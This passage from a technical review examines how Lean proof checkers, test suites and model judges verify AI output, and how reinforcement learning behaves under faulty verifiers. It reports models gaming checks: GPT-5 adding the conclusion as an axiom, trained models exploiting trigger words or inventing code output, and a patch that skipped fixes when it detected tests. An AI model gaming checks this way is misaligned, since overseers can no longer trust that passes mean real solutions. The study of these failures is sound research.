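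To solve a problem in Lean, the model writes the premises as axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then tries to prove the theorem or its negation. Kim and colleagues define *formalization gaming* as an unfaithful translation that makes a proof possible when a faithful translation wouldn't. The definition applies whether or not the model intended to cheat.

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both now old. In the first experiment, each model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. To put pressure on the models, the researchers told them to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in another. If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation allows at most one of these proofs. Some runs also included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

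In 40% to 76% of these runs, the models reported that they couldn't prove the required answer instead of forcing a proof. Each model proved both answers for 7 to 11 of the 203 problems from the FOLIO dataset. After the researchers removed problems with contradictory premises or wrong labels, no more than four remained. The hint raised the share of unfaithful translations among the wrong answers from 16.0% to 34.7%, but the number of cases rose only from 12 to 17. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming.

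In a two-stage version of the task, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem. In a separate step, it received them as fixed, along with the original English, and wrote the proof. This led to more wrong answers. On FOLIO, GPT-5 proved a wrong answer 111 times in three runs, compared with 21 times when it did everything at once and could choose its answer freely.

GPT-5 often changed the fixed statement. It added an axiom in 107 of 909 attempts, and in 59 of the 105 analysed cases the new axiom was the conclusion itself. GPT-5 tended to do this after failing to find a proof. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the statement in the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first.

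In one problem, a premise is about someone winning at a place, while the conclusion is about winning at an event. The problem doesn't supply the rule needed to connect them. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't prove the conclusion and added it as an axiom, but then gave "uncertain" as its final answer.

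A program can catch GPT-5's additions by comparing the statement before and after the proof, but this check misses DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations because the mistranslated statement doesn't change during the proof. A model judge can miss them too. In another problem, the judge didn't notice that DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The first experiment's finding of little gaming therefore covers only the kinds of gaming that the researchers could detect.

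### Faults in the proof checker

Lean checked the proofs correctly in all of these cases, but the checker can also fail. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that a bug in older versions of Lean, since fixed, affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. To guard against such failures, evaluators can use a patched version, ban features that require trust in more than the kernel, and list the axioms behind every accepted proof. Comparator, a tool from the Lean community, enforces restrictions on axioms and unsafe features. LeanEval, a public leaderboard for Lean proofs, checks submissions in a sandbox and allows no extra axioms. These safeguards don't check whether the formal statement is the intended one. For example, one project on Erdős's unit distance conjecture in Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists only Lean's three standard axioms,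 but its page says that its theorem is weaker than the LeanEval version.

### Choosing an answer by proving it

Some systems use proofs to choose between possible answers. In an early example, *Don't Trust: Verify* (2024), a model samples many solutions and translates them into a formal language. The system then selects answers that a proof assistant can verify over the most common one. As in the two-answers test, this works only if the translation is faithful, so the share of chosen answers that are right (the method's precision) depends mainly on the translation.

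Kim and colleagues' experiments amount to a simple version of this method, since their models were to answer "true" or "false" only with a proof. When a model did everything in one step and could choose its answer freely, 94% to 98% of its definite answers were right, and it answered "uncertain" on 27% to 43% of the problems. With two stages, the models gave definite answers more often, but the share that were right fell to between 70% and 91%.

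A right answer can still come with a statement that doesn't represent the problem. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports a check of 314 statements that a prover had proved in order to verify answers. An automatic classifier sorted them into four groups:

| Type of statement | Share | Faithful in the manual audit |
|---|---|---|
| True arithmetic identity | 40.1% | all six examined |
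| True claim about divisors, existence and the like | 33.4% | none of six examined |
| Trivial, with the same expression on both sides | 22.9% | none |
| Apparently false | 2.5% | the classifier had misjudged the ones examined |

Overall, about 43% of the proved statements were faithful. This figure is rough because it comes from one person's audit of 45 statements.

One of the unfaithful statements, for a problem whose answer is 129, required only a proof that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. Lin and colleagues' two-answers test could flag it, because the statement is also provable with 130 in place of 129.

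The lack of a proof is also only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. In the same audit, some statements were faithful but the prover couldn't prove them, and others contained errors that made them unprovable even when the answer was correct. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* therefore treats an answer without a proof as unresolved, not wrong. A system that works this way needs to report how often it reaches a verdict as well as its precision, since it could achieve high precision by judging only the easiest problems.

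## Training models on converted tasks

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and the checker gives each one a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The most widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the group's average, then adjusts the model to make above-average solutions more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every solution in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from it.

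A wrong verdict in a benchmark affects only the score, but in training it changes the model. Suppose the answer key gives 625 instead of 2500 for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers, as in the first section. Each time the problem comes up, solutions based on a misreading of the question are rewarded and correct ones are not, so the model becomes slightly more likely to repeat the misreading. A weak test suite has the same effect because it accepts the same wrong program every time the model writes it.

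### Errors that depend only on correctness

The simplest model of a faulty checker has two numbers. The false accept rate a is the probability that the checker passes a wrong solution, and the false reject rate r is the probability that it fails a right one. A right solution then earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns a. The model learns from the difference:

(1 − r) − a = 1 − a − r

The effect of a checker's errors on training depends on the rate at which it accepts correct solutions minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. This difference is 1 for a perfect checker. A smaller positive difference slows learning, and at 0 the rewards contain no information about correctness. Below 0, wrong solutions earn more reward on average than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

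The two checkers that Cai and colleagues compared on MATH-500 illustrate this, if one assumes that about 260 of the 500 responses were right:

- **Rule checker:** It accepted no wrong answers and rejected a fifth of the right ones, so the factor is 1 − 0 − 0.20 = 0.80. In a group of eight solutions, four of them right, the average reward would be 0.4. Right solutions would be 0.4 above it on average and wrong ones 0.4 below, where a perfect checker would put them 0.5 above and below.
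- **Model judge:** It accepted 70% of the wrong answers and rejected 31% of the right ones, so the factor is 1 − 0.70 − 0.31 = −0.01. A model trained on its verdicts would learn practically nothing about correctness.

The factor is only approximate for GRPO, which also divides by the spread of rewards within the group. The two kinds of error also don't always do equal harm at the same factor. Gupta and Joshi cite a code-generation experiment with a factor of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects, 14.6 when most were false accepts, and 20.8 without errors.

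If someone knows both rates, they can correct each reward by replacing it with (reward − a) / (1 − a − r). For the rule checker above, a pass would then count as 1.25, and right solutions would again average 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. But GRPO subtracts the group average and divides by the spread, which cancels this rescaling, so Cai and colleagues put the corrected values directly into the model's update.

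Cai and colleagues' second correction needs only r, which they estimate by having a small judge recheck a random sample of rejected answers. A pass gets the weight r and a fail gets r − 1. With r = 0.2, a right solution passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 and it is neither rewarded nor penalized overall. A wrong solution that always fails gets −0.8, so it becomes less likely. When they added errors at known rates, both corrections brought the results close to those of error-free training. They also report gains with errors that broke the assumptions of their error model.

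### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied the effect of random errors in test results using MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. They trained Qwen3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on 374 exercises and measured it on 90 others with the correct tests. During training they sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of programs, so that failing programs earned the reward. They decided at random whether to do this each time an exercise came up.

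Without reversals the model scored 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. This fits the simple model in which a reversed group pushes the trained model in exactly the opposite direction. If a share p of groups is reversed, the average push is 1 − 2p times the correct one. At 20% that is 0.6, which is enough to learn from.

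The intervals are wide, and the one at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues don't claim a general threshold, but other papers often cite the study as showing that training tolerates 15% noise.

The arrangement of the errors also mattered. Reversing the results of 10% of individual programs lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing every result in 10% of groups lowered it only to 0.891. An individual reversal can place one wrong program above the right ones in its group. Most of these comparisons rest on only a few runs.

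In a separate experiment, a language model acted as the judge, predicting test results instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached 0.871. With a four-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, even though the judge's rewards kept rising. This is what one would expect if Qwen3 8B had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, but each result comes from a single run.

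### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The simple model assumes that a and r stay constant. But a can rise during training if the checker falsely accepts solutions with a particular feature, because the model being trained can learn to produce that feature.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can compute the exact answers, they could start with a perfect checker and add one kind of error at a time. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on newly generated problems. With the perfect checker, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

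| Error added to the checker | What the model learned to do | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random false accepts or false rejects | nothing new | slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | avoid the marker | slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated words that fooled the language detector | slower progress |
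| Accepts answers within a fixed distance of the right one | give approximate answers | stalled at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | open with "Certainly" and then reason mostly correctly | stalled at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | write code and make up its output | fell almost to zero |

False rejects did less damage because the model could learn to avoid them and still had to be right to earn a reward. False accepts removed that requirement. With the rule for approximate answers, nearly every response passed by about step 50, so there was almost no difference left to learn from. (The rule is a much looser relative of the tolerance that lets 10,001 pass for 10,000.)

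The two trigger words had different effects because different behaviour came with them. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". With "python", the models wrote code that they couldn't run and then invented a result, rather than just inserting the word into a normal solution. For the problem above, whose answer is 79.637, one invented result was −33.054.

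Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases and found that the result depended on how often the model used the phrase before training and whether solutions containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases from below-average solutions led to collapse, and common phrases from above-average solutions led to a plateau. Rare phrases from below-average solutions disappeared before the model could learn to use them.

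The initial error rate was therefore a poor guide to the outcome of training. In one test, the checker accepted approximate answers only on one side of the correct value, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the outcome was worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards pushed the model towards errors in one direction.

Occasional accurate checks can help. When the researchers used the perfect checker on one step in ten, models that would have stalled mostly recovered. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Checking that often would be far too expensive for tasks where the accurate checker is a human expert.

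These errors were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with ordinary checkers. In one study, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Exact programs can fail in this way too if the conversion drops part of the task. On one logic benchmark, models had to find a general rule that explains some labelled examples, but the checker compared only the labels. Trained models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

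Wrong keys and false rejects usually do more gradual harm. When researchers replaced every key in a mathematics training set with one of the model's own wrong answers, the model finished 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than it did with normal training. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting a rule checker's false rejects raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

### Weak tests on programming exercises

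Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the false accepts that occur naturally in a published test suite. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 MBPP exercises. One copy earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per exercise. The other earned them for passing the extra tests from MBPP+ instead, about 105 per exercise. The training was otherwise identical, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds of 400 steps each. Zhang had registered the main hypotheses and the analysis before seeing the results.

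The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the extra tests did. On 292 exercises that neither copy had trained on, the copy trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher when both were graded with the extra tests. The upper limit for the gap was 0.75 points, half the margin that Zhang chose in advance as too small to matter.

Part of the additional reward was deserved. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and classified 47.57% as truly wrong (interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an illegal input or a time limit. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more problems with the extra tests. For two other small models, the truly wrong share was 45.37% and 62.78%.

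Training rewarded some programs with real bugs, but it doesn't seem to have taught the models to produce those bugs. False accepts (wrong programs that passed) made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. When right and wrong programs in a group both pass, they get the same reward, so the update doesn't favour the wrong ones. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false accept, so the update favoured only wrong programs.

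The experiment was small, with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short exercises. In runs of 800 steps with the two other models, the share of false accepts still didn't grow, though for one of them the data were too noisy to rule out a moderate rise. Both copies also gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unseen MBPP exercises, so a gap of 0.75 points would be at least a quarter of the gain.

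Better tests made more difference in a larger experiment. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 competition problems and wrote new tests aimed at almost-correct programs. The model scored 65.41 on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, after training with the CodeContests+ tests, and 67.84 with the new ones. Adding a small reward for passing some of the tests raised this to 68.39. The team was evaluating its own tests, and the model and problems differed from those in the MBPP experiment, so we can't tell from the two results how much of the larger effect came from scale.

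### What decides the outcome

The results of these experiments are easier to reconcile if we consider whether a single habit can earn a model false accepts on many problems. Plesner and colleagues' errors were random, so a model had no habit to learn. Egashira and colleagues' trigger words worked on every problem, so each use made the next one more likely. MBPP lies in between, because its errors are permanent but each weak test suite accepts wrong programs specific to its own problem. For the exercise with the most persistent false accepts, the 55 wrong programs that Zhang examined were all different.

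A stronger model might find a trick that works across test suites. One patch in Rajan's audit of SWE-bench tasks checked whether the tests were running and skipped the fix only when they were. That approach doesn't depend on the details of any one problem, so training could reinforce it on thousands of tasks. The MBPP result is therefore weak evidence about large models that train on software projects, where a program can often inspect its own tests.

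Developers can look for both problems before training. To find weak suites, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false accepts on the 77 exercises this check flagged, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Fixing the 18 worst suites would have removed about half of the false accepts.

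One can look for answers that pass many tasks without solving them by submitting the same empty answer, stock phrase or test-detecting program to each task and measuring how often it passes. Even a rare pass matters if the model can already produce that kind of answer. The checker's error rate can change as the model learns, so it also makes sense to have people or a more accurate checker review new samples throughout training.

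### Training provers on machine-made statements

People have written far fewer Lean statements than a prover needs for training, so developers also use autoformalized ones, many of which may be unfaithful. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), early work found that training on such statements could improve a prover.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, used this method on a very large scale to train AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover. A language model turned about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. For each statement, the system randomly chose whether to look for a proof or a disproof. Lean checked the result, and AlphaProof learned from both successful proofs and successful disproofs. Hubert and colleagues argue that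 every statement is useful practice "regardless of its fidelity" to the original problem.

The argument works because the prover's task is to settle the Lean statement, and Lean checks this almost perfectly. For example, the false version of the odd-numbers theorem has a short disproof at n = 1, and a prover that finds it is correctly rewarded. The translation error changes which problem the prover practises on, but it doesn't cause a false accept.

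AlphaProof's results support this. The share of hand-formalized test problems it solved rose as it trained on the machine-made statements. It proved 33.2% of a set of past olympiad problems and 27.9% of a set of university competition problems, with an average of two minutes of search per problem on one Google TPU chip. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it proved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of further training on each.

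That further training used variants of the target problem, such as simplifications and generalisations. It added about 15 points to the score of a 12-hour search on the two test sets. The variants deliberately differ in meaning from the original problem, so a statement doesn't have to match a problem exactly to be useful training for it. The results don't show how much better AlphaProof would have done with an equally large set of faithful statements.

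Some unfaithful statements make poor practice problems for a prover. The trivial version of the extreme value theorem, for example, teaches it almost nothing about compactness or continuity. If many statements have contradictory assumptions, a prover may learn to look for contradictions first, which wastes time on well-posed problems. *Aristotle* (2025), which describes the training of Harmonic's prover, reports a filter that removed trivial proofs. If the source included an informal proof, a model judge also removed formal proofs that didn't match it.

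False statements are useful only if the prover may disprove them. A prover that can only search for proofs will fail every attempt at a false statement and learn nothing from those attempts. Systematic translation errors can also give a prover practice in the wrong subject. With Mathlib's distance on `ℝ × ℝ`, for example, the points at distance 1 from the origin form a square. A prover trained on thousands of circle problems stated this way would get little practice with ordinary circles.

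The argument fails if the reward is for solving the original problem and the model writes the Lean statement itself. The model can then be wrongly rewarded for proving an easier theorem, and weakening the statement could work on every problem. Kim and colleagues found little sign of such gaming in their tests, but they didn't reward the models for it in training. Problems with an answer slot carry a similar risk even when the statement is fixed, since a solver can copy the problem's condition into the slot.

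AlphaProof's main training avoided the first problem because a separate model wrote the statements before the prover received them. Training the translator as well requires a different reward, usually a judge's verdict on whether the translation is faithful. Rewarding the translator whenever the prover succeeds would teach it to write easy theorems. Even with a judge, the translator can learn to write unfaithful statements that the judge wrongly accepts.

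## Whether the hard part moves into the conversion step

A prover in training can learn from proving an unfaithful statement, but the proof doesn't show whether a solver has solved the original problem. The reliability of a pass depends on how many statements are unfaithful and how often the solver is right.

### How far to trust a pass

Suppose a solver proposes answers to many problems. For each answer, a translator writes a Lean statement that the answer is right, and a prover looks for a proof. One statement in ten is unfaithful in a way that lets any answer through, for example because its assumptions contradict each other. The prover finds a proof for 80% of these, and for 60% of the right answers whose statements are faithful. (These rates are made up for the example.)

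A wrong answer can pass only through an unfaithful statement, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. A right answer can pass either way, with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62. If a share p of the proposed answers is right, then

share of passes that are right = 0.62p / (0.62p + 0.08(1 − p))

If half of the solver's answers are right, 89% of the answers that pass are right (0.31/0.35). That share falls to 66% if a fifth of the answers are right, and to 14% if one in fifty is. The translator and the prover are equally good in all three cases, but 8% of wrong answers pass each time, so a solver that produces fewer right answers has a larger share of wrong ones among its passes. If the solver succeeds once in fifty, 95% of the passes will be right only if fewer than about one statement in 1,200 is unfaithful.

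The formula assumes that a statement is equally likely to be unfaithful whether the answer is right or wrong. Lin and colleagues found no clear difference when they gave translators wrong answers to work from. But the specialised translators that Cornish and colleagues tested often repaired false steps, which lets more wrong answers pass than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that every unfaithful statement lets an answer pass. Many unfaithful statements are false, so right answers fail. This reduces the number of passes but doesn't make them less trustworthy.

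Suppose that when the prover fails, the translator writes a new statement and the prover tries again, up to ten times. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten conversions is unfaithful is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The chance that a wrong answer passes at least once is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, compared with 8% for a single conversion. An agent that rewrites the statement whenever a proof attempt fails is following this procedure, even if nobody planned it.

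Making ten attempts to prove one fixed statement is much safer than converting the task again for each attempt. A wrong answer can pass only if that one statement is unfaithful, so its chance of passing never rises above 10%, however many attempts the prover makes. It is therefore better to convert the task once, review the statement and reuse it.

| Share of answers that are right | One conversion | Any of ten conversions may pass | One reviewed conversion |
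|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 89% | 64% | 97% |
| 1 in 5 | 66% | 31% | 90% |
| 1 in 50 | 14% | 3% | 41% |

Each figure is the share of passing answers that are right. The column for ten conversions generously assumes that every right answer passes. The last column assumes that a reviewer removes four in five of the unfaithful statements and none of the faithful ones.

If nobody can review the statements, repeated conversion can still help, provided every conversion has to pass. With two independent conversions, a wrong answer passes both with probability 0.08² = 0.0064 and a right one with probability 0.62² = 0.38. For the solver that is right once in fifty, the share of passing answers that are right rises from 14% to 55%, but more than a third of the right answers that would pass a single conversion now fail.

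### Auditing a sample

When there are thousands of statements, people can review only a sample. By the same 3/n rule that applies to answer checkers, a reviewer who finds no fault in 60 randomly chosen statements can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 statements with no faults. Even at half an hour each, a quarter of the time FaithAlign's detailed annotation took per statement, reviewing 300 would take 150 hours of expert time.

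The limit also depends on how many faults the reviewer misses. A reviewer who overlooks one fault in five can claim only a limit of about 6% after finding no faults in 60 statements. Even 5% may be too high. In the example above, with 5% of statements unfaithful and one answer in fifty right, only 24% of the answers that pass would be right.

Anyone who wants to know how far to trust the passes should sample from the passes rather than from all statements. In the example, unfaithful statements are a tenth of all statements, but they account for 23% of the passes when half of the answers are right, and 88% when one in fifty is.

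Reviewers can also look first where faults are likely. Zhang and colleagues found that when their translating agent could read Lean's error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations it finished in one or two steps, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. A surprisingly easy proof is another reason to reread the statement, though it doesn't prove the statement is wrong. In the discussion of Erdős problem 124 in the Zulip Chat Archive, James Hanson thought it reasonable to guess that someone had written the problem down wrong, but warned that this was a leap, since nobody can rule out a three-page elementary proof even of Fermat's Last Theorem.

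### The case that the advantage survives

Checking stays easier than solving if a statement is short, a person reviews it once, and any number of solvers then use it. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), describe a clear example, Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 open conjectures. They took 50 of the Lean statements from Formal Conjectures, and Bloom chose a version where the library offered several. An autoformalization pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one against the original.

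Five models then attempted all 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours for each attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other four models settled none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra settled three more. One of these was Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931. The conjecture is that if the subsets of a set of n whole numbers between 1 and N all have different sums, then N must be at least some constant times 2ⁿ. Astra disproved it. Its two successful attempts took 27 and 84 hours, and Lean checked the results without anyone having to follow the argument first.

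Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on Astra's attempts. Reviewing the 18 new statements would have cost less than that, even at a full day for each, unless a mathematician's day cost more than $12,000. Later solvers can also reuse the statements. By 29 October 2026, the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting attempts by Epoch and by others.

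Other ways of grading open problems require work for every solution. In the second round of First Proof, which uses unpublished research problems, thirty referees graded 39 proofs in ordinary language, with two or three referees for each. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the organisers would have to repeat this effort for every new system. For another Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, people write a separate checking program for each problem. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a mathematician still has to confirm each solution that a program accepts before it counts. Epoch removed two problems from the benchmark in July 2026 because their programs couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

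*LeanMarathon* reports converting two research papers into proofs with 302 parts, but a reader who wants to know what the system proved needs to read only the seven target theorems and the definitions they use.

Failed attempts to settle a formal statement also help check its translation. An error that made one of Epoch's conjectures trivially true or obviously false would probably have given some model an easy success. Four models settled none of the conjectures, and 56 remained unsettled after 172 completed attempts by Astra. This is good evidence against gross errors in those 56 statements, but weak evidence against errors that leave a statement about as hard as the original.

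Widely used statements can still contain errors. *h1* (2026) reports proofs of eight targets from Formal Conjectures, two of them only after correcting the statements. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update to an older set of very hard mathematics problems addressed errors in 42% of them. When people reuse a flawed problem, the error affects every score until someone finds it, but one correction then fixes it for everyone.

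### The case that the difficulty moves

Lean's kernel can check a proof, but nothing comparable can check whether a formal statement means what its source means, so conversion may only replace one kind of expert reading with another. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of this problem in *LEAN-GAP*. They set out to translate all 1,966 exercises in *Abstract Algebra* by Dummit and Foote, a standard graduate textbook, and have released 430. Software turned the scanned pages into text and language models turned the text into Lean, both with little human work. Checking the statements took the most time, and the team found it the most technical and subtle part.

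One contributor rewrites each exercise so that it can be read without the book, then prepares the Lean statement. Lean compiles it, and a second mathematician compares the two versions. This care seems necessary, because OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced at least some Lean that compiled for 95.5% of the exercises, but a model judge rated only 51.2% of its files faithful. Lee and colleagues warn that they haven't calibrated the judge against experts. The agent also ran on GPT-5, now an old model.

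People made mistakes in this work too. One exercise asks for a proof that the inverse of a product a₁a₂…aₙ is the product of the inverses in reverse order. A contributor's handwritten Lean version left the inverses in their original order, which makes the claim false for most groups. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the error.

In another case the error was in the textbook. The exercise takes an odd prime p and a positive integer n, and claims among other things that 1 + p, raised to the power pⁿ⁻², does not leave remainder 1 when divided by pⁿ. For n = 1 the exponent is not an integer. A faithful Lean version still allows n = 1, and Lean evaluates 1 − 2 as 0, so the exponent becomes p⁰ = 1. The prover Aristotle found that the claim then fails for p = 3, because 4 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. The corrected version requires n to be at least 2.

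This method suits some of the exercises poorly because their solutions are so short. One asks for a proof that a group of six 2 × 2 matrices is non-abelian, meaning that the order of multiplication matters. A solver needs only to multiply two of the matrices in both orders. Anyone who can check the Lean statement could check that solution about as quickly.

If making and reviewing a statement takes c hours and reading one solution takes s hours, conversion saves time once there are more than roughly c/s solutions to check. With an hour for the statement and ten minutes for each solution, it saves time from the seventh solution. If a proof would take a referee a week to read, it saves time from the first. Converting a dataset of textbook exercises can therefore be worthwhile for training or testing many models, though converting one exercise to check one student's homework would waste time.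 Reading solutions is also unreliable, and skipping the conversion saves nothing if the reader misses errors.

Ordinary software requests are often closer to the homework case. A customer usually wants one program, and a second solver may never use the specification. Lahiri adds that most development changes existing code, so a specification has to cover the requested change and the behaviour that should stay the same. The specification is therefore longer than the request.

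Lahiri also describes ways to reuse specifications or keep them short. The tests that users approved in TiCoder remained useful as checks on later versions of the program. A *class invariant*, a condition that a data structure must always satisfy, can replace hundreds of specifications for separate functions, leaving much less for a person to review. So far, most of the evidence comes from small benchmark problems.

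### Making a faithful statement and recognising one

If models reliably wrote faithful statements, the difficulty of checking them would matter less. Zhang and colleagues measured both the writing and the recognition of faithful statements, using their 227 textbook statements. Their results suggest that recognition is now the weaker ability, at least with the judge they used.

With older models, translating a statement into formal language was clearly difficult. Zhang and colleagues ran the GPT-5.2 agent with eight combinations of tools. The best combination produced an accepted translation for 58.1% of the statements, but at least one of the eight did so for 77.1%. Trying several times therefore helped, but only if someone could tell which attempt was right.

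Human reviewers couldn't always tell whether a formal statement matched its source either. Three reviewers scored 59 outputs of Aristotle, and each pair agreed on 76% to 91% of them. In one case, the source assumed only that a series of real numbers converges. The Lean version used Mathlib's `HasSum`, which for real numbers also requires absolute convergence, meaning that the series still converges when every term is made positive. The extra assumption makes the theorem weaker. Both model judges and two of the three reviewers accepted the statement, and only a later check in Lean exposed the difference.

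The balance changed with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The later review of the translations that GPT-5.2, the judge, had rejected attributed 32 of the rejections to the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, seven to one of those two causes, and only four to the translators. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 gave different grades to two translations that Lean could prove equivalent.

Zhang and colleagues explain why this was likely to happen. Let e be the share of a translator's statements that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful ones that the judge misses, and f the share of faithful ones that it wrongly rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

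e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

With m and f both at 10%, the same judge does very different work for a weak translator and a strong one:

| For 1,000 statements | 30% unfaithful | 1% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections | 340 | 108 |
| Rejections that are real errors | 270 (79%) | 9 (8%) |
| Accepted statements | 660 | 892 |
| Accepted statements that are unfaithful | 30 (4.5%) | 1 (0.1%) |

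So stronger translators ease the problem even if judges don't improve. An expert who rereads every rejected statement has 108 to read instead of 340, and far fewer errors remain among the accepted ones. But most of the rejected statements are now faithful, and an expert who has just approved twenty faithful statements in a row may well approve the next bad one.

These results don't establish how good the newest translators are. The errors found among the rejected translations (0.5% of Astra's compiled translations and 1.4% of Opus's) give only lower limits on their error rates. FaithAlign showed that models still miss much of what is wrong with a statement when the material is longer and more specialised.

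### When the solver is also the converter

The calculation at the start of this section treats the solver's and translator's mistakes as unrelated, which is unlikely if one model does both jobs. In the earlier example, a model that misreads "the first 50 odd numbers" as the odd numbers up to 50 gets a sum of 625. If the same model then writes the Lean statement, it may well repeat the misreading and state that the odd numbers below 50 add up to 625. That is true and easy to prove, so the wrong answer passes. The statement isn't vacuous and has only one right answer, so neither a search for contradictions nor the two-answers test would flag it.

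Suppose that half of the solver's wrong answers come from misreadings that the translator repeats, and that the prover succeeds on 60% of those. Wrong answers then pass 34% of the time instead of 8%. If half of all the answers are right, the share of passing answers that are right falls from 89% to 65%. If a fifth are right, it falls from 66% to 31%. Kim and colleagues found little deliberate gaming when a model wrote its own statements, but honest misreadings also let wrong answers pass.

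A second model judge can miss most of the unfaithful translations that the first one accepts. Across all the systems in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 17 of those. An expert examined 70 translations that both models had accepted and found three unfaithful. If that rate held throughout, about 55 unfaithful translations passed both judges. Zhang and colleagues caution that agreement between the models isn't independent confirmation, because different language models make correlated errors.

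Coinciding errors are hardest to avoid when a model also replaces the proof checker. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* for research mathematics, where Lean often lacks the necessary definitions. A language model splits a proof into small modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary English, and the same model then checks them one at a time. In their tests on competition and research proofs, this method found more errors or raised fewer false alarms than asking a model to read the whole proof.

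However, the rewriting step can change the proof, for instance by supplying a missing condition, and the checker would then approve an argument that the proof's author never made. To limit this, the model can compare the rewritten proof with the original and repair any differences, though it may overlook its own misreading. Barkallah and colleagues also run the whole procedure several times and accept a proof only if every run does. This is the safe way to repeat the conversion, but it can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

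Epoch's benchmark avoids the problem by giving models a finished conjecture. Comparator, the tool that checks their submissions, rejects any proof whose theorem differs from the trusted copy. It also compares every definition the conjecture depends on, because a solver could otherwise leave the theorem's text alone and redefine one of its terms to make the theorem trivial. People who can't arrange an outside review can at least copy part of this design by having the statement written before anyone proposes an answer and leaving it unchanged once the search for a proof begins.

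### Which tasks keep the advantage

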